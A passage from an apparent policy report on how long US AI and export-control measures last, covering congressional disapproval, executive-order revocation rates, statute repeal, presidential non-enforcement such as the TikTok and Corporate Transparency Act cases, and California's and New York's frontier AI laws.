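Warren asked the Senate on 18 May to print the text of the GAO decision in the Congressional Record, and nobody objected (Congressional Record, 2026). In Senate practice, printing a GAO decision can start the Act's review periods for a rule that an agency never submitted, and the Commerce Department had not submitted this one. Members then had until about 17 July to introduce a resolution against the non-enforcement policy.

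No member appears to have introduced a disapproval resolution, and there is no record of a Senate vote on the policy. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Warren instead used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on 23 July that lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee demand information from the department.

In her letter to the department, Warren argued that the policy also affected another rule of January 2025, which requires chip factories to apply the presumption to their advanced chips. The Biden administration wrote that rule after Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used an intermediary to order chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The rule relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Warren argued that if the requirement was not enforced, factories could again make advanced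 chips for unvetted intermediaries in other countries.

The lack of a resolution is surprising, because Democrats had already used the act against a similar export decision. On 5 March 2026 Warren and ten other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026), which would have disapproved the department's one-year suspension of its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension began in November 2025, during the lookback period, so the act's time limits for senators restarted in 2026. The resolution reached the Senate calendar on 30 April.

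Democrats may have decided that another resolution would fail. They could force votes with 30 signatures but did not have a majority. In May the Senate rejected by voice vote a motion to take up a resolution disapproving the withdrawal of a consumer finance rule on state credit reporting laws (LegiList, *SJRES 129*, 2026). On 16 June it voted 46–48 against taking up a resolution on immigration appeals (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Blocks Move to Change Trump Immigration Review Board Rule*, 2026). Both resolutions targeted Trump administration decisions, and Trump could have vetoed either one even if it had passed both chambers.

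### Disapproving a non-enforcement policy

If Congress had disapproved the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule and overridden a veto, the policy would have lost its legal force, but the department would not have had to bring any cases. Courts rarely review decisions not to enforce, and nobody else can enforce export controls. The department could have continued not enforcing the rule without saying so.

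Disapproval would still have affected companies, because it would have treated the government's promise not to enforce the rule as though it had never taken effect, weakening their main defence against a future penalty. Pillsbury notes that companies also had to consider General Prohibition 10, a provision of the export regulations that restricts dealing in goods after someone has exported them illegally. A buyer, shipper or lender might therefore have insisted on a licence even if the exporter would accept the risk. Disapproval could have restored some of the rule's practical effect without any action by the department.

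The reissue bar would have prevented a second announcement in much the same terms. It might also have complicated the formal repeal of November 2026. Opponents could have read "substantially the same" broadly and argued that repeal gave companies the same relief as the disapproved policy. This argument is weak on the narrow reading, because repeal removes a rule, while non-enforcement leaves it in effect.

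A disapproval would be more useful after a change of president. A new administration can withdraw its predecessor's non-enforcement policy in a day, but a later one can readopt it just as quickly. If the new president's allies in Congress also disapproved the policy, a later administration that wanted to free companies from the rule would probably have to repeal the rule itself, which takes much longer for an ordinary rule.

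In 2021 a Democratic-controlled Congress used the act to restore federal limits on methane from oil and gas production by disapproving the Trump-era rule that had removed them. The same approach should work for the formal repeal of an AI duty. It is less certain to work for non-enforcement, because the restored duty would still depend on officials willing to enforce it.

### Frontier AI rules and the next Congress

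None of the 42 rules that Congress disapproved through 2025 concerned frontier AI, and there is no sign that it has disapproved such a rule since. The closest were rules on consumer technology, including the internet privacy rules it disapproved in 2017 and a rule on supervising large payment apps it disapproved in 2025.

Congress had a good opportunity to disapprove the Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, after the new Congress had met. Republicans held both chambers, and Trump opposed the rule and would probably have signed a resolution. But the Commerce Department wanted to replace the rule with other chip controls, and after a disapproval, chip companies could have argued that the replacement was substantially the same and therefore barred. The administration instead used a press release to end the rule in practice, which left it free to choose a replacement.

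The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips will give Congress another opportunity to use the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on 19 November, 45 days before the session must end, so it falls within the lookback period however the days are counted. If the department submitted it to Congress promptly, members of the next Congress can introduce a disapproval resolution in early 2027, and the Senate can use the fast track until about May.

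Congress could not disapprove only the parts it disliked. A disapproval would void the new controls along with the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, and would probably reinstate that rule. Members who wanted the old licence requirement for model weights back would have to give up the remote access controls, and Trump would probably veto the resolution.

That opportunity will have passed by January 2029, but a new president who wants to remove the November rule won't need it, because the Commerce Department can repeal an export rule faster than Congress can vote. The only real advantage of disapproving an export control, rather than repealing it, is that disapproval binds later administrations. With an ordinary AI testing rule, disapproval is usually both quicker than repeal and harder to undo.

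## How long executive orders and statutes last

Statutes generally outlast executive orders. The political scientist Sharece Thrower writes in The Fulcrum's *Trump's executive orders can make change* that orders "are not as durable as laws or regulations". But presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders signed since 1937, and Congress often rewrites or defunds earlier statutes. How much longer statutes last depends on which orders and statutes one compares.

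### Why no statute is permanent

Congress cannot bind its successors. The Supreme Court stated this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), and in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) it repeated that a later Congress is free to repeal or modify an earlier statute. If Congress passed an AI testing law in 2027 and barred its repeal before 2040, the Congress of 2029 could still repeal it by an ordinary statute. A clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal would fail for the same reason.

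A repeal does not always undo what people gained under the old law. In *Fletcher*, Georgia's legislature had cancelled a corrupt land sale made by the previous legislature, and the court let later buyers keep the land. But a duty to test AI models gives nobody such property, so Congress could repeal it without owing compensation.

Statutes last mainly because repealing one usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold is a Senate rule, and a simple majority can override it by reinterpreting the rules. Senators did this for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. They have kept the threshold for legislation, partly because each party expects to be in the minority again.

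### Repeal through budget reconciliation

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass some bills without 60 votes. Congress created the procedure in 1974 for changes to taxes, spending and the federal debt limit. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, in which they set targets for how much certain committees must save, spend or raise. The committees draft provisions to meet those targets, and the provisions go into a single bill. Senate debate on the bill cannot exceed 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it.

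The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. The Senate parliamentarian advises whether the objection is valid, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule. Congress can therefore use reconciliation to repeal a tax credit, a subsidy or a fee, but rarely to repeal a safety standard or a duty to report.

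The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, survived repeal attempts in 2017 even though reconciliation let Republicans avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Ragusa and Birkhead recount in *Congress in Reverse* that the party had won control of Congress and the White House after more than fifty symbolic votes against the law. But Republicans could not agree on a repeal, and their last attempt to undo much of the law through reconciliation failed 49–51 in July, although they held 52 Senate seats.

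That December they used a tax reconciliation bill to cut the penalty for not having health insurance to $0. The requirement to have insurance stayed in the U.S. Code but lost most of its practical force.

Opponents of an AI statute could try the same thing. If the law fined developers who skipped safety tests, a reconciliation bill might reduce the fine to zero, because fines are federal revenue. But the insurance penalty raised billions of dollars a year from millions of people, while AI fines would come rarely and from a few companies, so the parliamentarian might well decide that the budgetary effect was incidental. Enforcement money would be easier to cut than the fine if the AI statute provided that money directly instead of relying on annual spending bills.

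In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to use reconciliation to pause state AI laws by making the pause a condition of federal broadband money. The parliamentarian accepted a version of this, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

### How often presidents revoke executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) is the best-known study of how long executive orders last. It uses survival analysis on orders from 1937 to 2013 to estimate how different factors change the chance that a president will revoke an order still in force. Thrower expected orders to last longer if the president signed them under divided government, when the other party controls at least one chamber of Congress, because such orders tend to be more moderate.

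According to study notes on the article (Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*), presidents revoked 25% of the orders. The risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders signed under divided government, 30% lower for those based on recent statutory authority and 24% lower for those on foreign policy. These reductions are relative, so an order with a 1% chance of revocation in a given year would have a 0.8% chance if it had been signed under divided government.

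The result for divided government is fragile. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in Thrower's data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. The corrected results were broadly similar, but the estimated effects of the main political factors could shrink, disappear or reverse depending on which other variables the model included. The most robust finding was that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

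Lowande and Poznansky then extended the data to January 2021 and used a simpler test. They checked whether a president revoked each of 6,373 non-ceremonial orders during the next full presidential term. The average chance of revocation was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress.

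The chance was 6.6 points lower when an order had done something hard to undo, such as selling land, moving equipment or assigning property to a new use. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama recalled some military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, from local police. The Defense Department scrapped much of it. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on how much military equipment the police had.

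Revocation counts can exaggerate how much policy presidents reverse. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed one order that revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Revocation counts also often miss orders that no longer have any effect. An order that set up a commission in 1950 may still be formally in force although the commission finished its work decades ago. The share of orders that still have any effect is therefore well below three-quarters.

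### The revocations of 2021 and 2025

New presidents used to revoke only a small share of their predecessors' orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in 2001, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In each case, this was less than a tenth of the orders the previous president had signed.

Joe Biden reversed policy more aggressively. Ballotpedia (2024) counts 42 executive orders in his first 100 days, 21 of them aimed directly at revoking Trump administration actions. In his first five months, five of Biden's orders revoked 14 Trump orders on how the federal government makes rules and manages its staff.

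According to Wikipedia's *List of executive actions by Joe Biden*, Trump had revoked 67 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 41%, by 22 January 2025. A year later, The Washington Times (2026) put the total at 104, which is 64% of the 162, although the newspaper gives 62%.

Other counts differ because they include presidential memoranda, which are similar directives under another name. *Swept Away* (Rudalevige, 2026) counts 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 19 more executive actions that he rescinded in March.

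Trump's rate in the first year was almost six times the historical average for a whole term. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the average includes transitions between presidents of the same party, but a change of party raises the average by only a few points. An estimate based on the older data would have badly understated the risk to Executive Order 14110.

It is unclear whether the large-scale revocations of 2025 set a new pattern. Trump and Biden had run against each other, and Biden's Justice Department had prosecuted Trump. Political observers interviewed by The Washington Times disagreed about whether the revocations were about policy or a personal grudge. Biden's record in 2021 suggests that the change is not only personal. Large-scale revocation is also easy for a president, because one order can cancel dozens of others.

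The next president could revoke many orders. Trump signed 292 between 20 January 2025 and 22 October 2026, according to *Executive (Dis)Order*, an analysis by the democracy advocacy group States United. They include Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of frontier models. But Rudalevige warns against judging the importance of orders by their number. Trump has issued as executive orders what earlier presidents would have put in a memorandum or even a press release, including a complaint about weak water pressure in showers. Revoking orders like these would raise the number of revocations without changing much policy.

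### How often Congress repeals or amends statutes

Repeals of major statutes come in bursts. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead collected major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and summarised the results in *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (LegBranch, 2015). Congress repealed more laws when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority. Such a party has a backlog of laws it wants to remove and few internal disputes about which to remove first.

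A survival analysis of individual laws found that repeal became more likely as voters replaced the legislators who had passed a law and Congress moved away from those legislators' views. Repeal was less likely when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that one party's control of both Congress and the presidency made repeal only slightly more likely. The failure to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 fits this finding.

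Ragusa and Birkhead also classified every bill introduced in Congress over a 60-year period. They compared repeals with four other types of bill: new laws, amendments, reauthorisations and spending bills. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after allowing for other differences between the bills.

Ragusa gives several reasons why laws are hard to repeal. Sponsors of a new law can change its contents and trade votes until they have a majority, but a straight repeal offers only a return to the earlier policy. People who benefit from the law will fight to keep it. The party that passed it also has a reason to defend it, even if it works badly, because repeal would give the other party a victory.

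Ragusa finds that the risk of repeal is greatest in a law's first ten years and then drops sharply. But old laws are still sometimes repealed. In the 1990s a newly elected Republican majority helped to end the national speed limit after 21 years, the main federal welfare programme for poor families after 61 years, and the Glass–Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking after 66 years.

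Congress amends laws much more readily than it repeals them. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why some major laws keep their original terms while later Congresses strengthen or weaken others. They argue that the conditions under which a law passes, particularly divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate, affect its later stability. They also expect complex laws to change more often, because legislators cannot predict their effects well. They expect divisive laws to give later majorities more chances to reopen them.

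Federal programmes are less secure than the statutes that create them. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic programme set up between 1971 and 2003. It found that Congress often ended or restructured programmes and changed their funding, and was most likely to do so when its party balance differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created the programme. A change of party therefore threatens statutory programmes as well as executive orders, even if the statutes stay in force.

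### A forecast from 2025

As the new Congress began in 2025, Ragusa predicted that two recent laws, the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, had a good chance of surviving, although Republicans had promised to repeal them. The CHIPS Act subsidises American chip factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act subsidised clean energy, among other things. Companies stood to lose billions of dollars if Congress repealed either law, and many of their projects were in Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans had signed a letter asking their leaders not to repeal the energy tax credits "prematurely".

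The prediction was right about the CHIPS Act, and Congress even increased the act's tax credit for chip factories. But in July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to end or shorten many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits. The credit for new electric cars ended that September. The Inflation Reduction Act is still law, and its drug price provisions remain in force, so it would count as surviving in a study of complete repeals, even though the cuts could hurt a company that had planned a wind farm around the credits.

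The two laws also differed in how much Republican support they had when they passed. Seventeen Republican senators voted for the CHIPS Act, and 19 voted for the 2021 infrastructure law, which The Washington Times also lists as intact. The Inflation Reduction Act passed through reconciliation with no Republican votes, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut it back three years later. Three laws are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a statute's durability depends partly on who voted for it.

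### Why the two records are hard to compare

Lowande and Poznansky note that researchers have not directly compared the durability of policies made by presidents and by legislatures. Existing studies do not give a repeal rate for statutes to compare with the 25% for executive orders. Ragusa and Birkhead measure when repeals happen and how often repeal bills pass, while Maltzman and Shipan study amendments. Executive orders are also usually much narrower than major laws, so revoking a whole order may change less than amending one section of a statute.

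The comparison is also subject to selection bias. Statutes are harder to enact than executive orders, so the measures that become statutes tend to have broader support and might have lasted longer even as executive orders. Ordinary survival figures cannot separate the effect of this support from the effect of the legal form.

To pass the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 as an ordinary statute in 2023, Democrats would have needed at least nine Republican votes in the Senate. If they had found those votes, some of the same Republicans might have defended the duty in 2025. More likely, Republicans would have demanded a weaker duty or blocked the bill, so a statute with the same duty was probably not a realistic alternative to the fragile order.

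The legal form still matters. If the duty had been in a statute, Republicans would have needed at least seven Democratic votes in the 2025 Senate to repeal it, and the Byrd rule would probably have kept the repeal out of a reconciliation bill. Trump could have told officials to stop enforcing the duty, but a later president could have resumed enforcement without a new law.

### How far the averages apply to frontier AI

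For an executive order on frontier AI, the historical average of 11% is too optimistic if the next president comes from the other party. The 2025 rate of 64% may be too pessimistic, because it reflects one unusually hostile transition. A reasonable guess is about an even chance that such an order lasts through the new president's first year. The chance is lower if the order places a contested duty on companies, and higher if it involves only voluntary cooperation or addresses an uncontroversial security problem.

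Orders on AI also tend not to directly produce the kind of hard-to-undo outcomes that protected older orders. By Lowande and Poznansky's definition, an order that tells an agency to write a rule or make recommendations does not itself produce such an outcome. Executive Orders 14110 and 14409 mostly gave instructions of this kind. Since the Reagan presidency, only about one order in five has directly produced a lasting outcome, compared with a majority before the early 1950s.

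The studies of statutes are a less reliable guide, because Congress has not yet passed a statute that places general safety duties on frontier AI developers. Any such statute would begin in the ten-year period when repeal is most likely. It would also lack one of the main protections Ragusa describes, which is that laws such as Social Security give large benefits to identifiable people, who punish politicians for threatening them. An AI safety duty would benefit the public by preventing accidents, but a few developers would bear the costs, so the best-organised interest group may favour repeal.

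The national speed limit is a closer comparison for an AI statute than Social Security is, because the speed limit's benefits, like those of an AI statute, were mostly accidents that did not happen. Congress kept it for 21 years, even though it slowed down nearly every driver. An AI duty would burden only a handful of companies, so fewer voters would demand its repeal. Firms that audit AI systems could also gain a reason to defend the law, and developers that already comply might not want rivals to escape the cost. A serious AI accident would make repeal even harder.

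A statutory duty on AI developers would probably last much longer than the same duty in an executive order. The statute's main protection would be the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which applies whether or not the law has beneficiaries who would defend it. If the Senate abolished the threshold, the statute's advantage would shrink considerably, though opponents would still need to win both chambers and the presidency.

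The findings on federal programmes apply most directly to the government's own AI work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests companies' models with their agreement, needs money and expert staff every year. A statute could give it a permanent legal basis, but a hostile Congress could still cut its budget until it had too few staff to test models.

Amendment also matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the technology changes so quickly. A law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computation. Supporters would then need 60 Senate votes to update the threshold, so the same procedure that protects the law from repeal could let opponents weaken it by blocking the amendment.

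## Federal statutes that presidents have left unenforced

The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes a statute hard to repeal, but a president can still leave it unenforced. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", but courts seldom hold presidents to this because, under *Heckler v. Chaney*, they generally do not review decisions not to bring cases. Donald Trump suspended a 2024 law on TikTok for a year by executive order. The Treasury used an exemption clause to excuse about 99.9% of the companies that had to report under the Corporate Transparency Act.

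### The TikTok law

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. If ByteDance refused, app stores and hosting companies had to stop distributing and supporting the app in the United States. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, and TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical liability came to about $850 billion.

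Congress passed the TikTok law in April 2024 as part of a foreign aid package, by 360–58 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw on it. TikTok argued that the law violated freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025, as McAllister and Jin (2025) recount in *President Trump's Executive Order Halts TikTok Ban*.

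The ban took effect two days later. The next day, Trump's order *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (White House, 2025) told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. It also required a letter to each company stating that "there has been no violation of the statute" and that the company had no liability, including for the day before the order.

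The act allowed a president to postpone the ban once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump did not make that certification and instead signed four more orders delaying enforcement. The third of the five orders, the White House's *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay*, ran to 17 September 2025, and the fifth ran to January 2026.

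The assurances to companies also became more generous. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple, Google and others that the Justice Department was irrevocably giving up its claims against them. She reasoned that the act should not be read as limiting the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. On that view, a president could suspend almost any security statute, including one on frontier AI.

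The fifth order approved a plan for a joint venture to run the American app. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, Americans would control the venture and own most of it. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

The law therefore achieved part of its purpose without any enforcement action. ByteDance had long refused to sell, but it gave up control while a ban was still law. However, the president chose the timing, and the act let him decide whether the sale was good enough. ByteDance still owned the recommendation algorithm, which it licensed to the venture, and some members of Congress doubted that this met the law's terms.

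### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding Trump's veto, which concerned other parts of the bill. The act targets shell companies that hide criminals' money. It requires companies to tell the Treasury who their "beneficial owners" are, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies.

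Federal judges in Texas blocked the rule nationwide that winter, and the last of their orders stopped applying on 18 February 2025. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty to report beneficial owners against American citizens or companies. Within 24 days, its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, changed the regulations through an interim final rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), which exempted every company formed in the United States. The Commerce Department, by contrast, took eighteen months to repeal its unenforced chip rule.

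The Treasury made the exemption final in August 2026. The reporting requirements still cover 28,000 companies, all foreign, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons*. The Treasury expects annual reporting costs to fall from about $9 billion to about $22 million.

Unlike the TikTok orders, the exemption has some basis in the statute. Besides exempting 23 kinds of business, the act lets the Treasury Secretary, with the agreement of the attorney general and the Secretary of Homeland Security, exempt "any entity or class of entities" whose reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" in fighting crime. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) argues that the administration has therefore used a power Congress granted and has not rewritten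 the law.

The text sets no limit on the size of an exempt class, which helps the government. The second condition is harder to meet. Congress passed the act because American states let people form companies without naming their owners. The same brief quotes a House report that calls this secrecy "a primary obstacle to tackling financial crime". Reports from nearly all American companies seem likely to be useful against the problem they were meant to solve.

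### Lawsuits from both sides

Opponents of the reporting duty kept suing after the Treasury exempted them. A small-business association asked the Supreme Court to strike down the act so that no future administration could revive it, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. Twenty-five states supported the association and warned that the act "could spring back to life with a change in the administration", according to Leddy's *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*. An appeals court upheld the act in December 2025, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear this case and another.

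Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon on 27 October 2026 to cancel both the interim and the final rule. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), they argue that the Treasury exceeded its powers, gave no reasonable explanation and did not properly consult the other two departments. The exemption remains in force while the case proceeds.

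The states also want to stop the Treasury from deleting the ownership records that Americans have already filed. FinCEN plans to delete these records only once and will keep any filed after 10 February 2027, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The law firm Sidley says it is unclear whether deletion has begun (*State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). A later administration could restore the filing requirement by rule, but not the deleted records, so millions of companies would have to file again.

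The final rule also had a procedural flaw, because it took effect on the day of publication, without the usual 60-day wait for major rules. The Treasury claimed an exception, but GAO found that the exception did not apply (*Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, 2026). The finding has little practical value now because the 60 days ended two weeks before the states sued.

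### Missed deadlines, staff cuts and withheld money

An agency can also keep a statute from being carried out by never writing the rules it needs. The Corporate Transparency Act gave the Treasury one year to write the reporting rule, and the Biden administration took 21 months. The act also required changes to a separate rule on how banks identify their customers, due a year after the reporting rule took effect. More than a year and a half after that deadline, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network has not made the changes, though Davis Polk notes that it still accepts that it must.

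Courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but not to run a programme well. In 2015 the aid charity Oxfam won such an order against the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was more than four years late with its rule on oil and mining payments. Oxfam had a direct interest because it wanted to use the payment data. The commission finished the rule in 2016, and Congress later disapproved it.

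Staff cuts are harder to challenge. Employees can contest their dismissals, although courts often send them to labour boards first. States and other outsiders must show that the cuts deprived them of something the agency owed them. When the administration dismissed nearly 1,400 Education Department employees in 2025, states and school districts argued that the department could no longer do what its statutes required. A district judge ordered the department to reinstate the staff, but the Supreme Court let the dismissals go ahead while the case continued.

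Withholding money can have the same effect as dismissing staff. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits presidents' power to withhold funds that Congress has appropriated, and lets the head of the Government Accountability Office sue over violations. Private groups are in a much weaker position to sue. In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold $4 billion in foreign aid, finding that the act probably barred a suit by aid groups.

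States have done better where a statute entitles them to something specific. In 2025 the White House argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not lawfully draw its usual funding from the Federal Reserve. Twenty-one states sued, arguing that the bureau must give them data on consumer complaints and could not do so without money, as OPB's *Oregon and 20 more Democratic-led states sue White House* (2025) reports. The bureau's staff union sued separately. In September 2026 an Oregon judge ruled that the bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funding, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

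### Who is injured when the government does nothing?

A company that must obey a rule can nearly always show the injury needed to sue, since compliance costs money, but people who would benefit from enforcement usually cannot. In *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted Texas to prosecute her child's father for not paying support, and the Supreme Court held that she had no legal interest in somebody else's prosecution. Under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), individual members of Congress generally cannot sue merely because the executive has weakened their votes, so the 439 who voted for the TikTok package had no obvious grounds to sue.

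Even a business that has spent money on compliance may lack standing to sue. In 2013 the Obama administration announced that for a year it would not collect the penalties that the Affordable Care Act imposed on larger employers that did not offer health insurance. A Florida orthodontics practice sued because it had already paid to prepare for the requirement. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2014, finding that restoring the original deadline would not make up for the money already spent.

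The states suing over the Corporate Transparency Act have a better claim than the orthodontists, because their police and tax officials lose a source of evidence. But the Treasury can answer that the act lets it share records with states under certain conditions and does not guarantee them a complete database.

### What an unenforced statute still does

After a delay, the government began applying the Affordable Care Act's employer insurance requirement in 2015. In late 2017 the IRS started demanding penalties for 2015, even though President Trump had campaigned to repeal the law. No new legislation was needed. If the requirement had existed only in an executive order, Trump could have revoked it on his first day.

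The government can also penalize a company for past violations. Civil penalty cases have a five-year limit, so a company that hosted TikTok in January 2025 remains exposed until January 2030. A case is unlikely, because the company could cite Bondi's letters, which are much more explicit than most official assurances. It is less certain that an attorney general can forgive violations before they happen, since that comes close to suspending the law.

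That uncertainty affected what companies did. Apple and Google, two of the most important companies under the law, removed TikTok from their American app stores when the ban began. They kept it out for almost four weeks, despite Trump's order of 20 January and his promise not to enforce the law, and restored it on 13 February, after the attorney general had written to them.

The Corporate Transparency Act gives companies much less reason for caution. An American company that files no report today is following the regulations, so a later administration would have no violation to punish. If a court cancels the exemption, the company would still have a good defence for the period when the exemption applied, because the act penalises only wilful violations. A formal exemption that survives in court therefore removes a duty more completely than a promise not to enforce it. A later Treasury could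 narrow the exemption without going to Congress, but Davis Polk doubts that another administration would want to revive such an unpopular rule.

### A testing duty for frontier models

Suppose that in 2027 Congress requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities before release and to file the results with the Commerce Department. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. In January 2029, a president who opposes the law takes office but lacks the 60 Senate votes needed to repeal it.

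The new president could copy the TikTok orders on the first day, announcing a pause in enforcement and sending letters to the handful of companies concerned. If the law depended on testing standards that the department had not yet finished, officials could leave them unfinished. They could also dismiss the department's testing staff. If the law allowed exemptions in the public interest, the department could exempt every developer whose models had not yet caused serious harm, which might include every developer the law covered.

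Few people could challenge the pause in enforcement. Someone who fears an AI-assisted cyberattack would probably lack standing. Researchers would have a better case for standing if the law promised them published test results, but not if the results went only to the government. The most promising plaintiff might be a developer that still ran the tests and lost sales to a rival that released its model sooner. Courts often treat lost business as an injury, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may hesitate to sue.

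Developers would still have reasons to keep testing. A developer that skipped the tests in June 2029 could face a penalty case until June 2034, more than a year into the term of whoever wins the 2032 election. If someone then used its model to cause serious damage, the victims, who would not be bound by the president's letter, could sue for negligence. In many states, a court may treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. An order like Executive Order 14110 no longer imposes any duty once a president revokes it.

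How much an unenforced statute still matters to a company depends on the penalty. Apple and Google faced a theoretical liability that could have ruined them, but a $1 million fine would mean little to a company spending billions of dollars on computing power. A formal exemption would remove even the risk of a fine, and the next administration would have to write a new rule and hire new testers.

Delay also does more harm in AI than it did with TikTok, which was much the same app when the sale closed as when the ban began. AI developers can release several generations of models in a year. A president who resumed enforcement in 2033 could fine a company for a model it had failed to test in 2029, but if the company had published the weights, nobody could recall the model.

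## Frontier AI statutes since enactment: amendment, delay and preemption

Congress has not yet passed a statute imposing safety duties on frontier AI developers, so the record of AI statutes comes from the states and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and none has been repealed. But New York rewrote its law before enforcement began, and legislators in Colorado and the EU cut back or postponed broader AI laws shortly before the main duties were due to start. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to override state AI laws.

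### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The final vote in the state senate was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

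*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

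A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

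Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework. The act sets no level of safety that a model must reach and does not let California block a release. According to the act's opening findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, a year earlier.

The legislature does not appear to have changed the duties since. The state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to revise definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can make the changes.

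### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it allowed the attorney general to ask a court to enforce the ban (New York State Senate, 2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign or veto the RAISE Act. New York governors can also negotiate changes with legislative leaders and sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass those changes as a "chapter amendment", as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Hochul signed the bill on these terms on 19 December 2025, objecting in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".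 Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

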